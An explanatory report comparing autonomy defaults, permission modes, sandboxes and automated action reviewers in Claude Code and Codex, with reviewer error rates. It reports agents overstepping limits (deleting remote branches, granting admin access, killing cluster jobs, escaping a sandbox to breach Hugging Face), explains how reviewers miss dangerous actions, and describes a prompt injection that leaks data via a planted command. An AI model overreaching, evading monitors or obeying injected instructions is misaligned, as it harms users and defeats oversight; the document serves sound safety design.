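# Choosing default autonomy levels for deployed AI agents

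## What an autonomy setting controls

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending email or buying something. Its autonomy level is how much it may do without a person's involvement. Most agents offer several levels, and companies disagree about which should be the default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that a second AI model would check such actions instead, for subscribers who had not chosen otherwise. Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, still sends its approval requests to the user.

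Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a software developer told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project. Developers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, and deleting one from the server removes it for colleagues too. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the local copies. This is an example of overreach, which means taking an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

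Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for Claude Code, which determine what happens to the delete command. In Manual mode, the agent stops at the command and shows a permission prompt, which pauses it until a person allows or refuses that one action. Accept-edits mode allows file edits and simple file operations without asking, but a command like this one still triggers a prompt. In plan mode, the agent investigates, proposes what to delete and waits for the developer to approve the plan. In auto mode, the second model reviews the command instead of the developer. Anthropic's engineers expect it to block this one because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, and the agent must then find a safer route or ask. Don't-ask mode, meant for unattended scripts, refuses anything that would have triggered a prompt, so the deletion fails unless someone allowed it beforehand.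 In bypass mode, the command runs without a prompt.

Three of these modes are examples of approaches that other agents also use. Manual mode uses manual approval, in which a person answers the permission prompts. Auto mode uses an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Bypass mode is an unchecked mode, in which neither a person nor a model reviews the agent's actions.

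By default, Codex runs routine commands without asking, but it works inside a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access and cannot write to the project's .git folder, which holds the record of local branches. Deleting a branch on the server needs the network and deleting a local one needs that folder, so either should make Codex stop and ask the user, even without a rule about branches.

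### Agents and tool calls

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the inconsistency back to the 1970s and find it in the leading companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes control over the process, defining them as language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study in which some participants hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

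The important unit for an autonomy setting is the tool call. A language model on its own only produces output. A tool call is output that triggers a tool to run. The surrounding software reads the call, executes the command or sends the message, and returns the result to the model. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as working in a loop of planning, invoking tools, observing results and revising. The request about branches led to at least two calls, one to list them and one to delete them. Software can intervene after the model makes a call and before the call is executed, which is when permission prompts and automated reviewers operate.

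### Reach, stopping and who answers

In the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI describes the standard Codex setting with three entries: a sandbox, an approvals policy and a reviewer. These determine what the agent can access, when it must stop, and who responds when it does. Any autonomy setting determines the same three things, whether or not the product shows them separately.

Codex lets users separately set what the agent can access, when it stops for approval, and who answers its requests. Access can be read-only, limited to the current workspace, or unlimited. The agent can stop whenever it needs to cross the sandbox boundary, before any command outside a known-safe set, or never. Either the user or an automated reviewer, Auto-review, can answer its requests. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't change the agent's file access or network restrictions.

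The number of approval prompts is a poor guide to the damage an agent could do. Codex never asks for approval in read-only mode with approvals switched off or in full-access mode, but it can only read files in the first and has no sandbox in the second. Claude Code also separates when the agent asks for approval from what it can access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the isolation each way of working needs: none when a person reviews every action, none in auto mode (though a sandbox adds protection), and a container or virtual machine for a fully unattended run with the checks off.

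A standing rule can allow all actions of one kind, refuse them, or refer them to a person. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses a command applies in all six modes, including bypass. Who decides can also change during a session. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some actions, including most edits to files inside the project, never reach the reviewer.

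Besides reducing permission prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. With a request as vague as the one about branches, skipping a clarifying question could matter more than skipping a permission prompt. The developer can answer "Local or remote?" at once, but a permission prompt shows a finished command, and the developer has to notice that it points at the server.

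### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the best-known scale of this kind, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user, and illustrates them all with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

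1. The user as operator plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms while the user looks for reports, and completes lines of code while the user charts a dataset.
2. The user as collaborator shares the plan and the labour. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
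3. The user as consultant gives opinions and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work. The agent checks its references with the user, who can comment, pause it or request changes, but cannot take the controls.
4. The user as approver hears from the agent when it is stuck or wants sign-off on something consequential. It asks for credentials at a login page, and confirms the format before it compiles the report.
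5. The user as observer receives a finished report. There is an activity log to watch and an emergency off-switch, and no other way to intervene.

The model, the tools, the computer and the request are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, which is how well the agent can do the work. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised, like their example of an agent that can only call a calculator but does so all day in the background. Claude Code supports their argument, since its user can switch modes mid-session with the same model running, and the increase in the starting level announced in August was made by changing a setting.

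Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring an agent's level than when choosing it. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help, then with approvals, then with consultation and so on, until it reaches a target success rate. The agent's level is set by the least user involvement it needs to reach that rate. But a stronger model would need less help and so receive a higher level, even if its developers had changed nothing about when it stops. Capability also limits which levels are useful for a task, but the developer still has to choose among them.

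Current products also don't fit the five roles exactly. Claude Code in Manual mode does its own planning, as an agent with an approver would, but it needs permission for nearly every command, which Feng and colleagues count as low autonomy. Auto mode falls somewhere between approver and observer, since the user is mostly absent but can still step in. A second model also checks much of what the agent does, but the five roles don't account for these checks because they measure only the involvement of whoever made the request.

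### Defaults in late 2026

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. When a terminal session of Claude Code begins, the software checks first for an instruction given at launch, then for a saved preference, and uses the built-in default only if it finds neither. The default therefore matters most to people who never open the settings, and the company that makes the agent can change their autonomy level without them doing anything.

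In the August change, users with no saved preference received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Some users who had saved a different mode were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Pinned defaults did not change, nor did modes already set for a team by an administrator, the person who configures the agent for an organisation. The change first covered individual and team subscriptions. Version 2.1.283 then made auto mode the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code editor sessions on every plan. Manual mode is still called `default` in the configuration files, which is now a little misleading.

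The table gives the starting position of four products from the two companies.

| Agent | What it can reach | When it stops | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in a terminal or VS Code | Sandbox optional | Before most shell commands and network use | Automated reviewer; the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex, on the user's own machine | Current workspace, no network | When it needs the network or files outside the workspace | The user |
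| ChatGPT desktop app | Files in its workspace | When it needs additional access | The user |
| Most Claude apps, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Differs by app | Before actions, for an automated check | Automated reviewer |

The Codex row describes a folder under version control, where earlier versions of files can be recovered. In other folders, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. In the desktop app, users must first enable Auto-review or full access in the settings, which adds the option to a menu but does not select it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account from November, also describes Codex as running commands with limits on file and network access.

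The last row is the newest and the least documented. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps the following week, and that the safety data in its announcement came only from Claude Code. That data may not apply to office and browser work, which differs from coding. Edits to a project folder can usually be undone, but a sent email can't, and a purchase takes effect outside any workspace. When Claude Code operates the Chrome browser, its reviewer blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another site. This addresses data leaks, but not unwanted orders placed on the right site.

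### The competing positions

Almost no one proposes an unchecked mode as a general default. Anthropic reserves its unchecked mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, and OpenAI labels the equivalent "not recommended". The current disagreement is about which kind of check should be the default.

One position is that a person should review the agent's actions, either at each step or only when the agent reaches a boundary. Codex uses boundary reviews by default. Another position, which Anthropic has adopted, is that an automated reviewer should do this. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) call such a reviewer "a safer default" for coding agents in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, although the company still leaves it for users to turn on. A third position is that the level of autonomy should vary. An agent could read files freely but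 would be checked before deleting them, and it would get more autonomy as its record improves.

Much of the disagreement is over facts that need to be measured, such as how much more work people get done with fewer interruptions and how often something goes wrong as a result. If people routinely change the setting they start with, the default matters less than any of these positions assumes. If a developer facing the fortieth prompt of the day would approve the deletion of a colleague's branch without reading it, manual approval protects less than it appears to. But an automated reviewer also lets some dangerous actions through. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands got past Anthropic's reviewer in the company's own test. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the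 agent reads. A reviewer also blocks some harmless actions, which reduces the time saved by not asking.

Who should choose the setting is a separate dispute. The provider sees incidents across all its customers, the administrator knows which servers the organisation cannot do without, and the user knows what they meant by "old branches".

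## The case for asking a person, at each step or at a boundary

The main reason for an agent to ask a person before acting is that only the person who made the request knows what it covered. A developer who asks for a clean-up of "old branches", for example, may or may not mean to include the branches on the server. People who accept this reason still disagree about whether the agent should ask before every consequential action or only when it needs something outside its sandbox.

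### A permission prompt, step by step

Suppose the agent has listed the branches and now calls `git push origin --delete` with the names of the old ones. The surrounding software holds the call and checks it against the standing rules before showing the user anything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical order. Rules that refuse an action come first and override everything else. Rules that allow an action come next, to reduce the number of prompts. A person decides anything the rules don't cover. Claude Code also has a fixed list of tools, such as those for reading files and searching text, that never trigger a prompt because they can't change anything.

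If no rule already allows or forbids a command, the agent pauses and shows it to the user. In Codex, the user can approve the command once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, as OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Claude Code has a "don't ask again" option. These broader approvals work like standing rules and can cover more than the user intended. For example, Git uses the same `push` command to publish new work and to delete a branch on the server, so a developer who had allowed every `git push` would not see a prompt before the deletion.

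If the user refuses the command, the refusal goes back to the model. The user can attach a correction, such as "local branches only", and the agent can revise its plan to fit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also describes how an agent can pause when the user is away, notify them by email or Slack, and resume after approval.

Some companies would rather have an agent wait for approval than act without it. In *Permission modes*, Snowflake, which sells a data platform, advises customers to keep approvals on even for tasks that run overnight. A task that reaches a prompt will stall, but Snowflake considers this safer than a runaway agent. To avoid stalls, it suggests running a new task once and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs can proceed without prompts. Those approvals still apply on later nights, even if circumstances have changed.

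### Which actions count as consequential

Most designs that rely on human approval are more selective than Claude Code's Manual mode, so they need a test for which actions matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives one as a formula. The agent should ask a person if any of these conditions holds:

- *p* < *τ*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed and *τ* is the lowest acceptable confidence
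- the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions
- *cost* > *B*, where *B* is the most the agent may spend on its own

An agent that was 99% confident about deleting the branches would still have to ask, because the deletion is irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats sending emails and making purchases as irreversible too, so the spending limit would matter mainly for costs such as rented computing time. The confidence condition is the least reliable, because an agent that has misunderstood "old branches" could be very confident in the wrong plan.

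*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that works on web pages without a confidence estimate. Instead, its developers label each type of action in advance. They label uploading a file as always irreversible, so the user must approve it, and scrolling as never irreversible, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button could be either, since it might open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask the user. Even an agent designed around human approval therefore relies on a model to decide when to ask for some approvals.

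### What the person adds

In another incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. The user would probably recognise their own job, while any other reviewer would have to infer which one the user meant.

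Anthropic's engineers saw the same difficulty when they examined dangerous actions that their automated reviewer had allowed. In most cases, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent. Asking the user directly removes the need to infer consent.

This advantage depends on the user understanding what they are asked to approve. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise as one reason people approve commands without understanding the consequences. Someone who uses a coding agent because they can't write shell commands is unlikely to judge one well.

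Apart from any legal duty of oversight, human approval also makes it easier to establish who was responsible. Codex can log each approval or refusal and whether it came from the user or the configuration. An organisation can then trace a deletion to the person who approved it. But the log doesn't record whether that person read the command, and a company could blame an employee for an approval it had trained them to give routinely, forty times a day.

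Checking an action beforehand matters most when nobody can undo it. An activity log can help explain a deleted database or a misdirected email, but only a check beforehand can prevent one. An automated reviewer can also do that check, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify asking a person, and the case for doing so depends on what that person knows.

Anthropic accepts this case for some work. When it made auto mode the default, it recommended that users still review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. It explained that auto mode relies on classification and so can't eliminate risk. Its engineers had written earlier that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that few people review routine prompts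 that carefully, but a developer about to alter a production database may well pay more attention.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue more broadly for keeping people in control. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls, whereas Feng and colleagues rank them by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects a tool and its inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

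Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing and news reports, and listed 14 values that these systems affect. They conclude that, as autonomy increases, the risk grows for nine of these values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy. For the other five, including efficiency and assistance to users, they expect both benefits and risks.

They attribute this to developers losing the ability to set limits in advance. At the lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw. If it also has broad access to a computer, it can do much of what the user could, such as deleting files or paying with a stored credit card, without setting off any warning.

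Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. They acknowledge opposing arguments that full autonomy could offset human error, or that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too, but don't estimate how much that control would reduce the benefits.

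The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the mistake. The comparison with permission prompts is imperfect because the people who caught the error had independent evidence to check, while a user answering a prompt often has only the command and their own memory of the project. The example therefore supports giving reviewers better information as much as giving them a veto.

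The argument is also less specific about defaults than the paper's title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent with no restrictions fits this definition, but one inside a sandbox arguably doesn't, because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. So the argument counts against an unchecked mode on an ordinary computer, but it leaves open whether a person should approve every consequential action or only those that cross a boundary.

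They warn that operations that look safe individually could combine to cause harm, which actually favours the boundary. A user who sees one command at a time could approve every part of a harmful sequence, whereas a sandbox limits what the whole sequence can reach.

### Codex's two dials

Codex sets access and approvals separately, so the same approval policy has very different effects in different sandbox modes. The table combines the main choices that OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes.

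| Sandbox mode | Ask at the boundary (`on-request`) | Never ask (`never`) |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads files; asks before edits, commands or network use | Reads files only |
| Workspace-write | Edits files and runs commands in the workspace; asks to go further | Does the same work, but cannot go further |
| Full access | No sandbox boundary at which to ask | Runs anything without asking |

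Codex CLI's usual default for a folder under version control is workspace-write with `on-request`. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent blog post, reports that on August 20, 2026, OpenAI retired the stricter `untrusted` policy, which asked before any command outside a known-safe set. A user who wants to approve commands individually could still choose read-only mode with `on-request`.

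The operating system enforces the sandbox, and its limits also apply to every program that the agent's commands start, including package managers and test runners. This is an important advantage over asking a person to read commands, because a prompt for `python cleanup.py` shows almost nothing about which files the script will delete. In workspace-write mode, the script can't delete files outside the permitted folders, whatever it contains. OpenAI similarly says that users don't have to rely on the agent's intentions alone.

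By default, Codex still prompts for approval before using the network or editing files outside the workspace. Inside the workspace, the `.codex` folder is read-only, like `.git`. It can hold Codex's configuration, and an agent that could edit its configuration might loosen its own limits.

Connected apps need separate treatment because sending an email or making a purchase doesn't write a file in the workspace. Codex can ask before using an app's tool if the tool's description indicates side effects, and OpenAI says it always asks if the description marks the tool as destructive. This protection depends on the tool's developer describing it correctly. For an agent that mostly sends messages or buys things, those descriptions matter more than the limits on files.

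### Why network access starts switched off

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the risks of giving internet access to the cloud version of Codex, which runs on OpenAI's machines. The agent could leak code or passwords, download malware, or read a page containing a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted for the agent to follow.

In OpenAI's example, a developer asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The report includes a command to run to reproduce the error. Codex runs it, and the command sends the project's latest commit message, a note describing a change to the code, to an attacker's server. With network access off, the command couldn't reach that server.

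Software projects often need to download other software before they will run, so Codex cloud separates set-up from the agent's work. Set-up scripts have internet access and can use any passwords or keys they need. The system then removes those secrets and, by default, disconnects the internet before the agent starts. On a user's own computer, Codex can search the web without live access, using an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. Those pages could still contain hostile instructions, so OpenAI advises treating the results as untrusted.

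Users can also open the network partially, by listing permitted sites or allowing only requests that fetch information. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Anthropic's tests of data leaks include cases where the agent puts a password inside a web address, which a fetch request would transmit. OpenAI's ready-made list of common development sites includes github.com, where the hostile bug report in its own example appeared. The list would still block the attacker's server, but it wouldn't stop the agent from reading the malicious instruction.

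### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

The case for asking at the boundary depends on how often an agent needs to cross it. Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, based on internal use at OpenAI, in which 720 actions went outside the sandbox. OpenAI used an automated reviewer for those requests, but a person answering them would have been interrupted about once every 14 actions.

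Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the proportions depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox's configuration. The snapshot also doesn't include a comparison with an agent that had no sandbox. Many of the 9,280 actions may have been file reads, which wouldn't have triggered a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode either. The sandbox therefore removed at most 93% of the prompts that users would otherwise have seen, and possibly much less.

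The snapshot records whether an action crossed the boundary, not whether it was dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues describe many of the actions that crossed it as mundane, such as network calls and simple Python scripts. Some of the 9,280 could have damaged the project.

### The work of maintaining a sandbox

Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. According to Codex's documentation, users of Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, may have to install an extra security profile before the sandbox works properly, and finding the right list of websites can take trial and error.

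Even a correct setting may not take effect. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system for Codex, still in beta, that lets users block access to particular files, such as the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords. If an older sandbox setting remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex generally uses the older settings instead, so a user's rule protecting those passwords might not apply.

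Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, asked 68 users of coding agents about sandboxes. Twenty-six were using one, seven had stopped, and 35 had never tried. Among the 33 with experience, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents informally, through professional contacts, a startup community and a university course. A third of them worked in security, so the group may use sandboxes more than most developers do. But 26 of the 68 used Codex, which turns its sandbox on automatically, so some may have been using one without counting it.

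The survey also suggests a reply to the objection. Of the people who weren't using a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, while only about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. A default could reach those who had never considered it, if the company making the agent does most of the set-up. The Codex sandbox on macOS, for example, needs no set-up by the user.

The makers of coding agents have done very different amounts of this work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, rates Codex's sandbox as the most serious investment in the group. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and OpenCode has none and relies on permission rules. Independent developers are trying to provide what is missing. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) presents three prototypes that work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The simplest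 demonstration takes two commands to start, and the agent's commands can then reach only the folders and network hosts that the user allows.

### Useful work outside the boundary

Even a well-maintained sandbox interferes with some ordinary work, such as installing software, checking a server or publishing finished code, because these tasks usually need the network. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to contact google.com. They found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python script can do almost anything, that rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

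OpenAI addresses this by writing narrower exceptions. Its own staff can use Codex to view proposed code changes on GitHub or read server logs without approval, even though those commands run outside the sandbox. The company permits some websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its administrators also prevent staff from giving Codex full access. This avoids many routine prompts, but someone has to write the rules and keep them current.

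Even with exceptions, some requests inside OpenAI still cross the boundary. OpenAI uses automated review for these, while its product sends them to the user by default. This is some evidence against relying on a person at the boundary, at least in a company with a security team to write the policy and monitor the logs.

### Damage inside the boundary, and escapes from it

A sandbox protects what is outside it. *SideKernel* describes a sandbox that automatically shares the user's current folder with the agent, and Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can read, edit or destroy anything there. Asking a person for approval at the boundary doesn't prevent this, because the agent can do all of it without crossing the boundary.

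Version control is the main safeguard. Codex normally can't write to the `.git` folder, so if it ruins the project's files, the developer can restore the last committed version. Without version control there may be nothing to restore, so Codex recommends read-only mode for such folders. Any work since the last commit is still at risk, which is one reason OpenAI advises developers to commit often.

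A sandbox may also leave some tools uncovered, even when it is turned on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's optional sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools run outside it, as do connected tool servers and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points. Claude Code's permission settings still matter for those tools, even if the user thinks the sandbox contains the whole agent.

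An agent might also break through the boundary. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, so those agents had more reason to look for vulnerabilities than an agent tidying up branches. Bolin presents the Codex sandbox as one layer of protection that supplements OpenAI's safety training. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines the sandbox with automated review and monitoring.

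## The case for an automated reviewer

In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 Codex actions needed approval even inside a sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a second model should answer most such approval requests. Anthropic built auto mode for people who had given up on approval prompts and were running Claude Code unchecked, and for them almost any competent reviewer is an improvement. In August, Anthropic argued that auto mode is also safer than ordinary manual approval, partly because it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of them.

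A reviewer can often recognise overreach without private knowledge of the user's intentions. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The danger was clear from those commands, but a person or an automated system had to read them to notice it.

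Trębacz and colleagues also explain that the agent shouldn't approve its own requests, because its job is to finish the user's task and it therefore has an incentive to treat approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run, and its developers can test and improve that decision separately.

### From opt-in preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as an opt-in research preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said it would reach Enterprise and API customers within days and recommended using it in isolated environments. OpenAI released Auto-review in April, also as an option.

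Anthropic announced the new default on August 7, and it took effect a week later for individual and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers had to opt in until a later version extended the default to them. Most other Claude apps followed in October, seven months after the preview.

Anthropic makes exceptions for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for scripted runs, in which nobody is present to answer a prompt. Both start in Manual mode. In scripted runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something else to approve it.

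### How auto mode reviews an action

In the branches example, the agent's command to list what is on the server runs without review because it changes nothing. Edits to most files in the project folder also skip the reviewer, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Standing rules still apply, except for allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost any code. For example, Claude Code sets aside a rule allowing every `python` command but keeps one that allows only `npm test`.

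The command to delete the branches does go to the reviewer, along with most other shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The review has up to two stages:

1. In the fast check, the model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the command runs.
2. If it answers yes, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. Anthropic reserves this slower check for flagged actions because it costs more.

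During a review, the model checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user authorised. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the March block list, which included deleting remote branches. Under Anthropic's instructions, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion. When the reviewer blocks a command, it returns a reason, and Claude Code tells the agent not to get around the block.

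The developer can still approve the deletion in conversation, but has to be specific. According to Anthropic, telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting a branch's history, because the user hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers one action. In auto mode, some blocks, including those on sending secrets outside the organisation, stay in place whatever the user says.

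If the user says "don't push" in conversation, the reviewer should also block pushes that the normal rules allow. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Anthropic recommends a standing rule for anything that must never happen.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. These limits stop an agent from indefinitely trying to do something the reviewer keeps refusing, but they can't bring in a person during an unattended run. The March version ended such a run when it reached a limit, while the current version leaves the action blocked and lets the agent continue.

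### What the reviewer reads

Claude Code gives its reviewer the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instructions for Claude. It withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken justification could sway the reviewer. It also withholds the results of tool calls, since files and web pages may contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

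Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the reviewer worse at recognising overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through), but the reviewer blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The choice makes requests like "cancel my job" harder to review. The reviewer can see the job number in the command but not the search that produced it, so it can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context for some actions. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

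A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. To a reviewer watching the second agent, the first agent's instructions would look like the user's request, so the second agent's actions would appear authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the instructions before the second agent starts, and also reviews that agent's actions and final report.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

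Codex reviews a narrower set of actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only actions for which Codex would otherwise have paused to ask the user, such as accessing the network, editing files outside the workspace or visiting a new website. A shell command that wiped files inside the workspace could run without review in Codex, whereas Claude Code would normally send it to the reviewer. But Codex's sandbox limits what a command can reach even if no reviewer has recognised the danger.

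The Codex reviewer reads more of the session than Anthropic's does. It receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore check which job the search had returned. However, any hostile text in the tool results also reaches the reviewer.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

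### Anthropic's error rates, with an example

Anthropic published its first error rates in March, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks, on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The rate was 8.5% for the fast check alone and 0.4% for the two checks together.

The miss rate came from 52 real cases of overreach. The fast check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, so most of the full process's misses were actions the fast check had stopped and the slower check then released. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

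Seventeen percent of 52 is only about nine cases, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and a reviewer might also miss more of those cases.

To illustrate the rates, suppose a team's agents send the reviewer 10,000 actions in a week, of which 20 are overreach and 9,980 are harmless.

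| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fast check only | 848 | 19 | 1 |
| Both checks | 40 | 17 | 3 |

The slower check produces about 800 fewer false alarms a week but lets through about two more dangerous actions. Even with that reduction, 40 of the 57 blocks would be false alarms, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. A team that saw mostly mistaken blocks might come to distrust the reviewer, although a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry.

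The number of misses depends heavily on how often the agent overreaches. With 2 cases a week instead of 20, the team could expect about one miss every three weeks. With 200, it could expect 34 a week. The number of false alarms would barely change.

False alarms alone could account for the block rate at Gusto, a payroll software company. Anthropic says that about 10% of Gusto's sessions include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions under review would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one block.

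The rates may have changed since March, because the reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and has different rules. For example, the current rules generally allow pushes straight to a project's main branch, which the March rules blocked.

### OpenAI's figures

Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore had to step in three times instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

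Trębacz and colleagues tested for false alarms on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This test treats the staff's approvals as correct, which is awkward because the same article argues that people often approve commands they don't understand. A refusal could therefore have been an error by Auto-review or a correct response to a problem the person missed.

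OpenAI tested Auto-review on artificial cases of dangerous actions because its internal traffic contained too few real ones. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overreach cases and missed 9.7%. The cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of cases drawn from real incidents, but only 5.7% of artificial data leaks. Because the companies tested on different kinds of cases, their figures don't show which reviewer is better.

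### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to overwrite the branch's history, which the user hadn't mentioned, and the reviewer treated the user's request as consent. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

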